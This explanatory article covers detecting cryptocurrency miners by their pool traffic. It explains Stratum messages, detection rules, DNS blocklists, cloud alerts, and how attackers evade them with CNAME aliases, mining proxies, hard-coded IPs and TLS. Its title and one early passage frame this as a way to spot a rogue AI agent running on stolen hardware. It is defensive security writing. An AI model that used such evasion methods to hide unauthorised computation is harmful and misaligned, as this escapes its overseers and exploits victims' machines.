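# Detecting and blocking cryptocurrency miners by their mining-pool traffic, and how an AI agent's traffic differs

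## Why a hijacked miner has to talk to a server

Cryptojacking is mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computer without permission. An attacker breaks into a server, laptop or cloud account and installs a mining program that runs around the clock. The attacker keeps the coins, while the owner pays for the electricity and hardware. Botnets that mined bitcoin appeared in 2011. *Cryptominers’ Anatomy*, a series by the web delivery and security company Akamai, reports that universities are now among the most frequent targets, along with cloud and hosting firms.

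Defenders can search each machine for a mining program. They can also look for its network traffic, because the program has to stay in contact with a server that assigns work and credits the results. Some of the same methods might help against an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out) running on stolen hardware, since it would also have to send and receive data. How much carries over depends on which features of a miner's traffic identify it.

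### Proof of work, blocks and rewards

A cryptocurrency records payments in a blockchain, a public list of blocks that each hold a batch of transactions and a pointer to the previous block. In a proof-of-work currency such as Bitcoin or Monero, computers compete to add the next block by guessing. A miner takes the contents of a proposed block, adds an arbitrary number, and runs the result through a hash function, whose output nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If the output falls below a target, the block is valid and the miner who found it receives newly created coins. Otherwise, the miner changes the number and tries again.

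The target sets how hard this is. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019), a security firm's review of the hash function that Monero uses, describes the classical target as a required number of zero bits at the start of the output. Every extra zero bit doubles the expected number of guesses. Monero expresses the target as a "difficulty", the average number of guesses needed to find a block. The Monero project's technical specifications give an average of one block every two minutes and a reward of 0.6 XMR (the currency's unit) per block. The network recalculates the difficulty after every block from roughly the last day's results, so adding machines lowers the expected reward per guess and doesn't produce more coins.

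Each guess is also independent of the ones before it, so a machine that has failed for a year is no closer to finding a block than one that started a minute ago.

### Why small miners join pools

The expected time for a machine mining alone to find a block is the block interval multiplied by the network's hash rate (guesses per second) and divided by the machine's own hash rate. In early November 2026, MiningBoard's *Monero Difficulty* listed the network's hash rate as 6.91 billion, which is the difficulty of about 829.6 billion divided by the 120-second block interval. The rate varies only a little. CoinWarz's *Monero Hashrate Chart* showed 6.52 billion in May 2026 and a record of 7.54 billion that January.

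*Xmrig*, a page of benchmark results that users uploaded between December 2023 and December 2024, lists 5,859 guesses a second for a 16-core Intel server processor of the Cascade Lake generation. The network is about 1,179,000 times faster. Since the network takes an average of two minutes to find a block, this server working alone would take an average of about 2.36 million minutes, or four and a half years.

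| Processor | Guesses per second | Expected wait for a block, alone | Average earnings per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-core Cascade Lake | 5,859 | 4.5 years | 0.00037 XMR ($0.18) |
| Median of the uploaded results | 14,464 | 1.8 years | 0.00090 XMR ($0.44) |
| 96-core AMD Zen 4 | 56,763 | 169 days | 0.0035 XMR ($1.72) |

The dollar amounts assume a Monero price of $484.28, the figure for 23 November 2026 in Finanzen.net's *So lohnend wäre eine Monero-Investition von vor 1 Jahr gewesen* (2026). They are probably too high for a hijacked machine, which is usually also running its owner's work.

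Each guess is independent of the ones before it, so the 16-core server has an 80% chance of finding nothing in its first year and a 37% chance of finding nothing in the four and a half years it needs on average. Few attackers can count on keeping a stolen server that long.

A mining pool is a server that removes the gamble by splitting mining work among many miners and dividing the reward by work done. To measure the work, the pool gives each miner a second, much easier target. An output that meets the easy target is a share, a partial solution that the miner submits as proof of work done. Suppose the pool sets the target so that the 16-core machine finds a share about every 30 seconds, which takes about 176,000 guesses. The machine submits about 2,880 shares a day, and chance moves that count by only about 2%, so the pool has a good estimate of how much the machine calculated. Roughly one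 share in 4.7 million also meets the network's full target and is therefore a block. The miner can't claim the reward for itself, because the block already names the pool as the recipient.

The largest of the 71 pools listed in MiningBoard's *Monero (XMR) mining* had 30.7% of the network's hashrate in early November 2026. A pool that size finds a block about every six and a half minutes. By joining it, the 16-core server can earn 0.00037 XMR a day, minus a 0.6% fee, instead of waiting for a single 0.6 XMR reward at an unpredictable date.

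Many pools don't pay a miner until its balance reaches a minimum, though, and the minimums on MiningBoard's list range from 0.001 to 0.25 XMR. Our server would reach the lowest in under three days and the highest in nearly two years. An attacker with a hundred such servers, all earning for one wallet address (which identifies the account the pool credits), would reach even the highest in a week. This is one reason hijacked machines tend to mine for the same address, and why that address is useful to an investigator.

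### Why Monero

Bitcoin is a poor choice for an attacker using hijacked servers, because specialised chips that compute only its hash function do practically all of the mining, and a general-purpose processor earns almost nothing against them. Monero's community wrote its own hash function, RandomX, to keep such chips out. Monero's developers say they aim to make mining-specific hardware "unfeasible". They have not fully succeeded, since MiningBoard lists a specialised rig from the manufacturer Bitmain at 212,000 guesses a second. But the fastest AMD machine on the same list makes 92,000 and uses less electricity per guess (5.4 joules per thousand, against 6.4 for the Bitmain rig), so the ordinary processors in hijacked servers can still compete.

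Monero also attracts attackers because its payments are hard to trace. Anyone can follow a bitcoin payment from address to address on the public blockchain, but Monero mixes the real sender with 15 decoys, hides the amount, and generates a fresh address for each payment. According to Akamai, an attacker may pass up a more profitable coin for one that is harder to trace. The second part of Akamai's *Cryptominers' Anatomy* adds Zephyr, a smaller coin, to those that suit malicious mining. The privacy features of these coins protect payments on the blockchain, but they don't hide the network traffic between a miner and its pool, which is separate from the blockchain.

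An honest owner would lose money mining for 18 cents a day, because a server that draws 200 watts uses 48 cents of electricity a day at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. An attacker can still profit because the victim pays for the electricity. Akamai cites an estimate by Sysdig, a cloud security company, that victims lose about $53 for every dollar the attacker makes. Attackers also mine on many servers at once. Akamai followed one who had been active since at least June 2018 and averaged 300 XMR a year. At the difficulty of November 2026, mining that much would take around 2,200 servers like the one in the example.

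### What happens when the connection fails

Mining needs a low-bandwidth but constant connection, according to *How to Detect Cryptocurrency Miners?*, a 2019 study by Veselý and Žádník of Brno University of Technology. The study cites earlier measurements in which miner and server exchanged messages every 30 to 100 seconds. The constant connection matters for two reasons.

The simpler reason is that a pool credits only the shares that reach it, so a miner earns nothing for a share that never arrives, however much electricity went into computing it.

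A miner also can't save up results and submit them later, because the work goes stale. Every proposed block contains a pointer to the latest block on the chain. When anyone finds the next block, which happens every two minutes on average, that pointer is out of date, and further guessing on the old job can't produce a valid block. A machine that loses its connection therefore has a couple of minutes of useful work left, and anything it calculates after that earns nothing.

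A large attacker could do without a pool, since only small miners need one to even out their luck. An income of 300 XMR a year equals 500 blocks, more than one a day, and an operation of that size could tolerate the randomness of mining on its own. But its miners would still need fresh jobs whenever the network finds a new block, or their work would go stale. Supplying those jobs requires a full Monero node, which stores about 250 GiB of blockchain (about 100 GiB in a trimmed version) and exchanges new blocks with the rest of the network. Putting a node on every hijacked machine would be slow and conspicuous, so it makes more sense to have one server follow the chain, send jobs to all the other machines and collect their results. Some attackers stay with a public pool and put a mining proxy in front of it, a relay that gathers many miners' connections and forwards their work.

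Blocking every public pool doesn't necessarily block every miner, but each hijacked machine still needs to reach some server every few minutes, which makes the server a weak point. *Cryptominers' Anatomy* (Dahan, 2025) reports that Akamai got an attacker's proxy banned by submitting invalid shares through it, which shut the mining operation down.

### What a defender can see

A defender who controls the network but has no software on the infected machine can draw on four kinds of evidence.

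DNS queries usually come first, because a machine that connects to a pool by name has to ask a DNS server for the matching IP address. The name often shows that it belongs to a mining pool. Veselý and Žádník give examples that contain the coin's abbreviation and a region, or the name of the hashing algorithm. The defender can log the query or refuse to answer it. But the miner sends no query if its configuration already contains the IP address, and an encrypted query to an outside DNS service hides the name.

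Routers and monitoring probes produce flow records, each of which summarizes the packets of one connection. A record lists the connection's addresses, ports, transport protocol, times, packet count and byte count, but not its content. In the traffic that Veselý and Žádník examined, a miner and its server often stayed in contact for several hours and exchanged mostly small packets, often of 40 to 120 bytes. The port number is of limited help because pool operators choose it freely and often pick the ports for web and mail traffic, which firewalls tend to leave open. Flow records take little space to store and are still available when the traffic is encrypted. But they are only circumstantial evidence, because many harmless programs also hold a connection open for hours and send little data over it.

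If a connection's packets are readable, their contents show whether it carries mining traffic. Most miners use Stratum, a protocol for receiving jobs from a pool and submitting shares. Unencrypted Stratum messages are plain text and include the account or wallet address. Reading packet contents, called payload inspection, takes far more computing power than keeping flow records and doesn't work on encrypted traffic.

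Even an encrypted connection starts with some unencrypted data. In TLS, the standard encryption method on the web, the client's first message normally contains the name of the server it wants and a list of the encryption methods it supports. The list varies between programs, so it can serve as a rough fingerprint. The server's certificate is also readable in the older version 1.2, but version 1.3 encrypts it, and a more recent extension can hide the server name too. A mining program may also leave the name out.

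### How to read the accuracy figures

Studies of detection methods report three measures that are easy to confuse. Suppose 10 of a network's 1,000 connections are mining, and a detector raises 29 alarms, 9 of them correct.

- Recall is the fraction of real mining traffic that the detector flags: 9 out of 10, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the fraction of harmless traffic that it wrongly flags: 20 out of 990, or about 2%.
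- Precision is the fraction of alarms that are correct: 9 out of 29, or 31%.

Because mining is rare, even a detector with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate raises mostly false alarms. If one connection in a hundred were mining, more than two thirds of its alarms would be wrong, and on real networks mining is much rarer than that. Veselý and Žádník trained a traffic classifier (a model that labels traffic as mining or not from features such as packet sizes and timing) on fifteen minutes of traffic from three large Czech organisations with over 50,000 users. The data held 273 cases of mining and 356,574 of other communication. The classifier caught 95.3% of the mining and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the rest, which works out at about 260 correct alarms and 9,270 false ones, a precision below 3%.

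No security team could check that many alarms by hand every quarter of an hour, so Veselý and Žádník automated the checks with active probing. Their program sends the suspected server a mining handshake, checks whether it responds as a pool, and stores the result for next time. They report that the combined system made no errors on this data, and explain that this is because the same system had produced the labels. A miner that the classifier missed and whose server was not on the list would have been counted as harmless traffic, so the 95.3% is recall among miners that the system could already confirm.

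## What the Stratum protocol reveals

Besides the account that earns the coins, an unencrypted Stratum connection reveals every job and every share.

Stratum messages are lines of JSON, a text format that pairs names with values, sent over an ordinary TCP connection. Each request contains a method (the action requested), its parameters, and a number that the reply repeats. The original specification left many details open, so pools and mining programs differ in how they implement it. *Under the Dark* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023), a study of unpublished mining pools, describes the three most common dialects and names them after Bitcoin, Ethereum and Monero.

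### A Monero session, message by message

The miner opens the connection and sends a `login` request containing its wallet address. The request also has a password field, which pools seldom use and most mining programs fill with the letter x, according to Veselý and Žádník. The request may also identify the software. *Stratum mining protocol*, documentation for the open-source mining program XMRig, gives an example in which an `agent` field contains the program's version number, the operating system and the compiler.

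If the pool accepts the address, it replies with a session identifier and the first job. The job has these main fields:

- `blob` is the data to hash: 152 characters that describe the proposed block, with a gap for the number that the miner varies.
- `target` sets how easy a share is.
- `job_id` labels the job so that the pool can match shares to it.
- `height` is the block's position in the chain.
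- `seed_hash` is a value that RandomX needs to set up its calculation.

An observer who reads the target and times the shares can calculate how fast a machine is mining. The target in the XMRig example is `b88d0600`, which is hexadecimal for 429,496 with the lowest byte first. Dividing 2³² by that number gives 10,000, the average number of guesses per share. The target in Zhang and colleagues' example, `ffff0100`, gives about 32,768 guesses per share. The 16-core server from the previous section would find a share at that difficulty every 5.6 seconds on average.

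The miner sends almost nothing while it guesses. When it finds a share, it sends a `submit` request with the session identifier, the job's label, the number that worked and the resulting hash. The pool checks the hash and replies with the status "OK" or an error. The miner then continues the same job and may find more shares. When the network finds a new block, the pool sends a new job without waiting for a request. reaster.dev's *How pools dispatch work and miners send shares back*, a page on a developer's personal site, lists only two other methods in the Monero dialect: `getjob`, which asks for work, and `keepalived`, which keeps an idle connection open.

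After the login, the session identifier replaces the wallet address. A sensor that starts recording partway through a connection therefore captures the shares but not the account they earn money for. To get the address, the defender has to capture the start of a connection, for example by interrupting the current one and recording the login when the miner reconnects.

### The other dialects

*Hardening Stratum, the Bitcoin Pool Mining Protocol* (Recabarren and Carbunar, 2017) reconstructs the Bitcoin dialect from 13 days of traffic between one mining machine and F2Pool, a large pool. The miner first sends `mining.subscribe`, which needs no account, and then `mining.authorize`, with a username and an unencrypted password. The pool sets the difficulty of a share in a separate message and sends jobs as `mining.notify`. Each job includes a flag for whether the miner should drop all earlier jobs.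 Unlike a Monero miner, a Bitcoin miner repeats its username in every share, so an observer can start recording at any time and still learn the account.

| Dialect | First request | Where the account appears | Reply if the first request succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | `mining.subscribe` | Second request and every share | Subscription details and a value for building jobs |
| Ethereum | `eth_submitLogin` | First request | `true` |
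| Monero | `login` | First request | Session identifier and first job |

A dialect's name is only a rough guide to the coin being mined. Litecoin and Zcash pools use the Bitcoin dialect, and most Ethereum pools and miners supported both the Bitcoin and Ethereum dialects. Ethereum has since stopped using mining, but offshoots such as Ethereum Classic still use it. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded mining traffic from three of these offshoots for *CryptoCatch*.

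Browsers don't let web pages open plain TCP connections, so mining scripts in web pages use WebSocket, which starts as a web request and then becomes a two-way channel. Bijmans, Booij and Doerr (2019), in *Inadvertently Making Cyber Criminals Rich*, date the boom in browser mining to 2017, when a service called Coinhive released a miner that any website could include.

The WebSocket connection usually runs inside an encrypted web connection, so a network sensor can't read the messages, but the server's name was often enough to identify mining. *A Retrospective Analysis of User Exposure to (Illicit) Cryptocurrency Mining* (2020) looked for browser miners on North American research and education networks with more than 100,000 users, using the server name in the first message of each encrypted connection. Most of the mining scripts in the study connected to a pool's own WebSocket servers, which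 were typically on subdomains that began with "ws", such as ws1.coinhive.com.

Before Stratum, Bitcoin miners used getwork, in which the miner requested each piece of work over HTTP. Getwork became impractical as mining hardware got faster. Its intended successor, getblocktemplate, was never widely adopted between pools and miners, according to Bitcoin Optech, though many pool servers use it to get transactions from their own Bitcoin node. Stratum, which came out in 2012, drops HTTP and lets the pool push new jobs as soon as it has them. It also gives the miner an extra field to vary, so a fast machine can work longer on one job.

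### What a detection rule looks for

An intrusion-detection rule searches packets for particular strings and raises an alarm when it finds them. In the Bitcoin and Ethereum dialects, method names such as `mining.subscribe` and `eth_submitLogin` have little other use, so a rule can rely on them alone. Monero is harder to detect because its method names include `login` and `submit`, which any web application might also use. A good rule for Monero needs to match a combination of messages and fields, such as a login followed by a reply that contains `job_id`, `blob`, `target` and `seed_hash`.

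Zhang and colleagues counted a server as a pool if its reply contained every field name of a known successful reply, or if it returned the same error code and message as a server they had already identified. Searching for the field names separately instead of as one fixed string also helps, because JSON allows optional spaces and any order of fields, and real implementations differ in both.

A keyword rule can still detect a miner if it misses the login. *MineShark* (Xi, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a detection system for a network's connection to the internet, searches at most twenty packets of a suspicious connection for keywords. If the miner submits a share every 30 seconds and gets a job every two minutes, twenty packets cover a little over two minutes and include about four shares. MineShark searches only connections that a traffic classifier has already flagged, because a keyword search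 of all traffic would be too slow to keep up.

None of this works on encrypted connections, and Shi and colleagues say that most pools now offer encryption.

Port numbers are much weaker evidence of mining than message contents. Between May and October 2022, Zhang and colleagues tested over 100 million address and port combinations from an internet provider's flow records and found mining services on 425 ports. They then counted the days each port was active for stealthy pools, the research term for mining proxies and private pools with unpublished addresses. Port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic, accounted for 19.2% of the active days, and port 80, which carries unencrypted web traffic, accounted for 15.2%. Ports 5555 and 3333, which reaster.dev lists among the typical Monero ports, accounted for only 7.9% and 6.5%.

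Flagging only ports 5555 and 3333 would therefore have missed more than 85% of this activity, while flagging port 443 would catch most web browsing. The port is more useful when it doesn't match the content. For example, readable JSON on port 443 is worth investigating, even if it turns out not to be mining, because almost everything else on that port is encrypted.

### When a match is misleading

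The Electrum Bitcoin wallet is the most obvious source of false alarms. Stratum was originally Electrum's protocol for fetching information about blocks and payments, and the wallet still uses it. A rule that flags any Stratum-like exchange will flag people checking their balance. Requiring the exchange to include a mining method solves this, since a wallet has no reason to request a job or submit a share.

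Researchers' active probing can also cause false alarms, because most of the servers they test have nothing to do with mining. Zhang and colleagues sent about 128 million handshakes a day, half of them unencrypted. A rule that checks only the request would raise an alarm for each unencrypted handshake that reached its network. A rule that also requires the server to reply with a job would raise an alarm only if the server is a pool.

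Even a correct match shows only that a machine is mining, and the person responsible may be authorised to use it. Veselý and Žádník mention students and researchers who mine on university servers, and a case in the subsidised housing of Czech members of parliament. The login sometimes helps distinguish these people from an intruder. Some pools require a registered account name, and some miners add an email address so that the pool can warn them about outages, either of which may help identify the person. The same wallet address on dozens of unrelated servers looks much more like an attack. But if the miner connects through a mining proxy, the attacker can keep the real wallet address on the proxy, so the login on the victim's network won't contain it.

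### How much data a miner sends

Mining produces so little traffic that its volume is unlikely to attract attention. A diagram in *MineShark* shows the packet sizes in one mining connection: 302 bytes for a job, 217 for a share, 105 for the pool's confirmation and 66 for the TCP acknowledgement that follows each of them. If a miner submits a share every 30 seconds, as in the earlier example of the 16-core server, and receives one job for each new Monero block, every two minutes, the traffic totals about 1.6 MB a day.

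| Exchange | Bytes each time | Times per day | Bytes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share, confirmation and two acknowledgements | 454 | 2,880 | 1,307,520 |
| Job and acknowledgement | 368 | 720 | 264,960 |
| Total | | | 1,572,480 |

This averages 18 bytes a second. Slightly more than half of the traffic, about 0.86 MB, goes from the miner to the pool.

The calculation leaves out logins, keep-alive messages and lost packets that are resent. It also assumes that every message gets a separate acknowledgement, although TCP can attach one to the next message and save a packet. Differences in message size affect the total more than any of these. The slides for Xi, Fu and colleagues' *MineShark* talk show a Monero session with a 556-byte job, a 300-byte share and a 130-byte confirmation. With those sizes and the same assumption about acknowledgements, the total rises to 2.1 MB.

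The estimate can be checked against Recabarren and Carbunar's measurements of a Bitcoin miner, which sent 0.47 MB of messages and received 3.85 MB over 24 hours, not counting packet headers. Subtracting 66 bytes of headers from every packet in the estimate, including acknowledgements that carry no message, leaves 0.43 MB sent and 0.28 MB received. The amounts sent are close, though partly by luck, since F2Pool's miners submitted between one and four shares a minute. The measured amount received is almost 14 times the estimate. Bitcoin's job messages are much bigger than its shares, and the pool also sent more packets than the miner did. A reasonable range for one miner is therefore about one to five megabytes a day, depending on the coin and the pool.

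A faster machine doesn't necessarily send more traffic. The pool raises the difficulty of a share for a fast miner, so that thousands of miners don't flood it with results. Under that policy, a 96-core server produces about the same traffic as a 16-core one while earning almost ten times as much. The traffic volume on one connection is therefore a very poor measure of how much computing power an attacker has taken.

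### What an eavesdropper can learn about earnings

An observer can still estimate the computing power behind a connection from the difficulty and timing of its shares. Recabarren and Carbunar tested how well this works because they were worried about eavesdroppers who target miners. They mention Venezuela, where intelligence police hunted Bitcoin miners to extort them or seize their equipment. A defender can use the same method to estimate what an intruder earns from a hijacked machine.

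The researchers ran an AntMiner S7, a Bitcoin mining machine, at clock speeds from 100 to 700 MHz to imitate miners of different power. Each run lasted 24 hours so that they could compare their estimate of the day's payment with what F2Pool actually paid.

With access to the full packets, the method is straightforward. A Bitcoin share of difficulty 1 takes an average of 2³² guesses, and a share of difficulty *D* takes *D* times as many. The machine's speed is therefore:

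guesses per second = *D* × 2³² ÷ average seconds per share

The eavesdropper reads the difficulty *D* from the pool's messages, counts the accepted shares, and uses both to calculate the miner's speed. The eavesdropper then converts that speed into earnings at the pool's published rate. The estimates were off by 1.75% to 6.5%.

More surprisingly, an eavesdropper could do this without reading any messages, using only the kind of log that an internet provider might keep, with times, addresses, ports and connection flags. Such a log doesn't include the difficulty, *D*, but F2Pool started every new connection at 1,024 and waited for at least 50 shares before changing it. An eavesdropper who knew this only had to time the first 50 packets that the miner sent after connecting.

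At 200 MHz, for example, the pool accepted 51 shares in 153.6 seconds, or about one every three seconds. From this, the formula gives 1,460 billion guesses a second, about 8% above the machine's real speed of 1,347 billion. Across the runs, the payment estimates from timing were off by between 0.53% and 34.4%, and were 9.49% too high on average. Errors of this size are unsurprising, because chance alone moves a count of 50 shares by about 14%. The only remedy is to wait for the miner to reconnect and measure again.

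To use the timing method, an eavesdropper has to recognize the pool by its address and port and know its starting difficulty. The test covered only one pool and one model of machine, in 2016. Recabarren and Carbunar used timing to work out how much a known miner was earning, which is easier than finding a miner among thousands of other connections.

They also showed that someone who can alter the traffic can steal a miner's work. Stratum could not verify who sent a message, so their program inserted its own jobs into the victim's connection and submitted the resulting shares under its own account. In five hours it intercepted 72 shares, and the pool accepted 23 of them.

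Recabarren and Carbunar thought that encrypting everything was the wrong solution, partly because it wouldn't hide the timing of messages and partly because it would require too much computing. By their measurements, TLS would add about an hour of computing a day for a pool server with 16,000 miners, compared with 12 seconds for Bedrock, the extension they proposed. Bedrock encrypts only the difficulty and a secret value that becomes part of each miner's puzzle. The miner also reports its speed in encrypted form when it connects, so the pool no longer has to measure it at a difficulty that everyone knows. The objection about computing is weaker now that many pools offer TLS. But TLS still doesn't hide the timing of messages, and traffic classifiers use that timing to detect encrypted mining.

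### Stratum V2

Stratum V2 is a redesign of the protocol that encrypts the messages between miner and pool and lets both sides check that nobody has altered them. This prevents the kind of theft that Recabarren and Carbunar demonstrated. According to an article on index.vn, the new version also uses less bandwidth. Its messages are in a compact binary format instead of JSON, so rules that search for `mining.subscribe` or `job_id` find nothing. The pool's address, the port, and the size and timing of the packets remain visible.

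In 2023, Zhang and colleagues left V2 out of their study because few miners used it. Support has since grown. ForkLog (2026) reports that AntPool, F2Pool, Foundry and four other organisations joined the group that develops V2 in May 2026, and that these new members together control at least 75% of Bitcoin's hash rate. Joining doesn't commit a pool to moving its miners to V2, so this figure doesn't measure use. Bitcoin Index's blog post *Stratum V2 in 2026* (2026) puts actual use at 15–20% of Bitcoin's hash rate but gives no source, so the estimate is at best a rough guide.

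Even if every Bitcoin pool adopted V2, it would make little difference to cryptojacking. The group develops V2 for Bitcoin, while attackers on hijacked servers mostly mine Monero, which has its own dialect of Stratum. Attackers can already hide a Monero miner's traffic more simply by sending the same Stratum messages over TLS.

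## Evidence from blocklists and DNS records

TLS hides the messages between a miner and its pool, but the miner usually has to look up the pool's name before it can connect. That lookup is easy to monitor because almost every network already uses a resolver, the server that answers its machines' DNS queries.

### One lookup, from the miner to the log

Suppose an attacker configures a miner to use pool.supportxmr.com, the server name of the Monero pool SupportXMR.

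1. The mining program asks the operating system for the matching IP address, and the operating system sends a query to the network's resolver.
2. If the resolver has no recent answer in storage, it asks the DNS servers responsible for supportxmr.com.
3. The resolver returns the pool's IP address. If logging is on, it also records the time, the name and the address of the machine that asked.
4. The miner connects to the pool's IP address and sends its login.

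A defender who controls the resolver can have it check each requested name against a blocklist before answering. If a name matches, the resolver can answer as usual and raise an alert, which leaves the miner running while someone investigates. It can also refuse, typically by replying that the name doesn't exist. Backup servers are common, according to Veselý and Žádník, so many miners then try another pool. A refusal can therefore add the backup's name to the log.

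The resolver can also give a false answer that sends the miner to a sinkhole, a server the defender controls. A Monero miner sends its login first, so the sinkhole receives the wallet address without imitating a pool. A Bitcoin miner sends its account only in its second request, so the sinkhole may have to answer the first one. If the miner uses TLS, the sinkhole must accept TLS too, and the connection fails if the miner checks the server's certificate.

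Redirection can also help locate the infected machine. In a large network, machines often send their queries to a local server that forwards them, so the main resolver's log contains only the forwarder's address. But the connection to the sinkhole comes from the infected machine itself.

A miner can look up a pool's domain once and stay connected for hours, so a lack of further queries doesn't mean the mining has stopped. Sou (2023), in *Crypto Census*, proposes an alert for five or more requests to cryptocurrency domains at five-minute intervals. If applied only to DNS queries, this rule would miss a miner with a stable connection. It would work better on a miner that keeps failing to connect and looks up the domain again each time.

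### How to build a blocklist

Public pools have to publish their server names because honest miners need them. *Mining for Better Threat Intelligence*, by the security company ReliaQuest, describes an automated way to collect these names. A program downloads lists of active pools from mining statistics sites and searches each pool's website for connection instructions. If it finds none, it uses tools to list the domain's known subdomains and keeps the subdomains that contain a coin's name or a mining term. It then looks up the IP address for every name.

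The subdomains matter because a pool's website and its mining servers usually have different names. The pool at nanopool.org, for example, has a mining server at xmr-us-west1.nanopool.org. One pool can also have many servers. Shi and colleagues collected 124 service addresses from the top ten pools for Bitcoin, Monero and two Ethereum offshoots, with separate addresses for different coins, regions and types of encryption. A single blocklist entry for a pool's main domain can cover all its subdomains, but it also matches the website.

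Veselý and Žádník built their catalogue by hand from the instructions of the biggest pools. They also tried to generate server names by combining coin abbreviations, country codes and pool domains, but this produced far too many names that didn't exist. The catalogue regularly looks up each name and actively probes every address it gets, so an address that has stopped serving a pool is no longer listed as a confirmed server.

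Sou's program collects a wider range of sites, including exchanges and coin projects as well as pools. It starts from known cryptocurrency sites, follows their links, and keeps pages that contain enough different cryptocurrency terms. It then checks the front page of each subdomain, which removes most news sites and forums that only mention the subject.

Sou wrote the program because many open-source lists were months or years out of date and rarely gave sources for their entries. Sou recommends rerunning it at least once a month. Even a fresh list covers only publicly advertised pools. Veselý and Žádník could not include Bitfury's private pool, which had about 3% of the hash rate at the time, because it had no public page with connection details.

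### Blocking by name or by address

Domain entries tend to last longer than IP entries, because a pool can move to a new server and keep its name. Veselý and Žádník warn that cloud providers often reassign addresses between customers, so a mining server's address may later belong to an unrelated machine. An outdated IP entry misses the pool at its new address and blocks whoever has the old one.

A current address can also cause false matches if the server has several uses. Akamai mapped more than 25,000 nodes of Monero's peer-to-peer network and searched for malware that contained their addresses. Some nodes also hosted unrelated services, such as a copy of Python's package library, so Akamai removed those nodes from the analysis.

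If a blocklist entry includes a port as well as an IP address, a firewall can block a mining service on port 3333 without blocking a website on port 443 of the same server. The port may also show which coin the machine is mining, since pools often use a different port for each. But the entry won't match traffic to any other port the pool opens.

The main advantage of IP entries is that they don't depend on DNS. A firewall can stop a connection to a listed address even if the miner never made a DNS lookup, or made one that the resolver never saw.

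### Alerts from cloud providers

Cloud providers can readily use both kinds of list because they run the network and usually the resolver. AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types* describes the alerts that Amazon's threat-detection service raises for rented servers, including one cryptocurrency alert based on DNS logs and another based on flow logs. A miner that looks up a listed name and connects to a listed address can trigger both, but one with a hard-coded address can trigger only the flow-log alert. Alerts based on flow logs don't cover traffic over IPv6, the newer internet addressing system.

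Google Cloud's *Malware* documents an alert named "Cryptomining Bad IP" and describes searching flow logs and DNS logs for known malicious domains and addresses. *Connection to cryptomining pool* describes a rule from Datadog, a monitoring company that works across providers. Flow records normally contain only IP addresses, so Datadog adds threat intelligence to them and raises an alert if the destination's domain belongs to a pool.

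| Alert | Data | Trigger | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, `BitcoinTool.B!DNS` | DNS logs | Query for a cryptocurrency-related domain | High |
| AWS, `BitcoinTool.B` | Flow logs | Contact with a cryptocurrency-related IP address | High |
| AWS, `BitcoinDomainRequest.Reputation` | DNS logs | Query for a cryptocurrency-related domain with a poor reputation score | High |
| Google Cloud, Cryptomining Bad IP | Flow and DNS logs | Contact with a known malicious domain or IP address | Low in the published example |
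| Datadog, connection to mining pool | Flow data and threat intelligence | Destination domain categorised as a mining pool | Not stated |

AWS's category covers any "Bitcoin or other cryptocurrency-related activity", not just mining, and AWS notes that a server used to manage cryptocurrency may also trigger the alert. In an answer on AWS's community forum, titled *how to invistigate the source of bitcointool alerts*, the security companies Proofpoint and CrowdStrike are given as sources of the listed domains, so the alert partly depends on how quickly those companies update their lists.

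None of these alerts proves that a miner is running. Datadog tells customers to check for a jump in processor use and find the process responsible. AWS's *GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring finding types* describes a version of the alert that uses monitoring software on the server to link the contact to a running process. The documentation explains how the alerts work but isn't evidence of how many miners they catch.

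### Known pools behind other names

An attacker can avoid a simple domain blocklist with a CNAME record, a DNS entry that makes one domain an alias for another. The attacker registers a harmless-looking domain, makes it an alias for a public pool and puts only the alias in the malware.

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, measured how often this happened. They collected about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to early 2019 and identified 1.2 million of them as mining programs or supporting tools. They extracted wallet addresses and server names by inspecting the files and observing what they did when run in isolation. They then looked up every domain to see whether it pointed to a known pool. Since an attacker might have changed or deleted an alias by then, they also searched a service that stores old DNS answers.

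They found 215 aliases, of which 176 pointed to the pool minexmr, 21 to crypto-pool and 14 to dwarfpool. The true number was probably higher, because the method finds an alias only if the history service recorded it and the pool is publicly known.

The researchers also grouped related samples into campaigns and used the pools' public payment records to estimate earnings. Only 1.1% of the 2,235 Monero campaigns used aliases, but aliases were much more common among the campaigns that earned the most.

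| Campaign earnings | Campaigns | Used an alias | Used a mining proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 XMR | 2,013 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 100 to 1,000 XMR | 154 | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 XMR | 53 | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Over 10,000 XMR | 15 | 26.7% | 20.0% |

The top group has only 15 campaigns, so 26.7% is four. They may have earned more because aliases kept them off blocklists, but the richest campaigns had also run for longer, which gave them more time to earn money and adopt new techniques. One of the four was the most profitable campaign in the study, which the researchers named Freebuf after xt.freebuf.info, an alias for minexmr. It mined more than 163,000 XMR, about 22% of the total for all campaigns. Another of its aliases, x.alibuf.com, pointed to minexmr at one time and crypto-pool at another. An alias also lets an attacker change pools without updating the malware on every victim.

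An alias does little to hide a mining pool from a defender who controls the DNS resolver. To answer a query for xt.freebuf.info, the resolver has to follow the alias to the pool's real name and then get the pool's IP address. A filter can therefore catch the pool by checking every name in the answer, not just the name in the original query. A blocklist of IP addresses also catches it.

The same table suggests that an up-to-date blocklist could have blocked most of these campaigns, since at least eight of the richest 15 and about 96% of all 2,235 used no alias or proxy that the researchers could detect. These figures probably overstate how well blocklists work, because the earnings came from public pools' records, which exclude attackers who mined only through private pools.

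These figures describe malware from 2019 and earlier. Later research, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, has focused on proxies and private pools. A proxy or private pool evades a list of public pools more thoroughly than an alias does, because neither its name nor its IP address belongs to a known pool. But Akamai reported in 2025 that the miners in the samples it had examined still most often connected directly to public pools, usually with a readable wallet address. It gave no percentage.

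### When the lookup is missing or hidden

A miner that connects to an IP address contained in the malware doesn't need a DNS lookup. Akamai analysed one such miner from a campaign whose attacker registered the domain custompool.xyz on 29 April 2022, three days after the malware first appeared on the scanning service VirusTotal. The miner connected to the attacker's proxy by its IP address, so a DNS blocklist would not have stopped it even if the list had included the domain.

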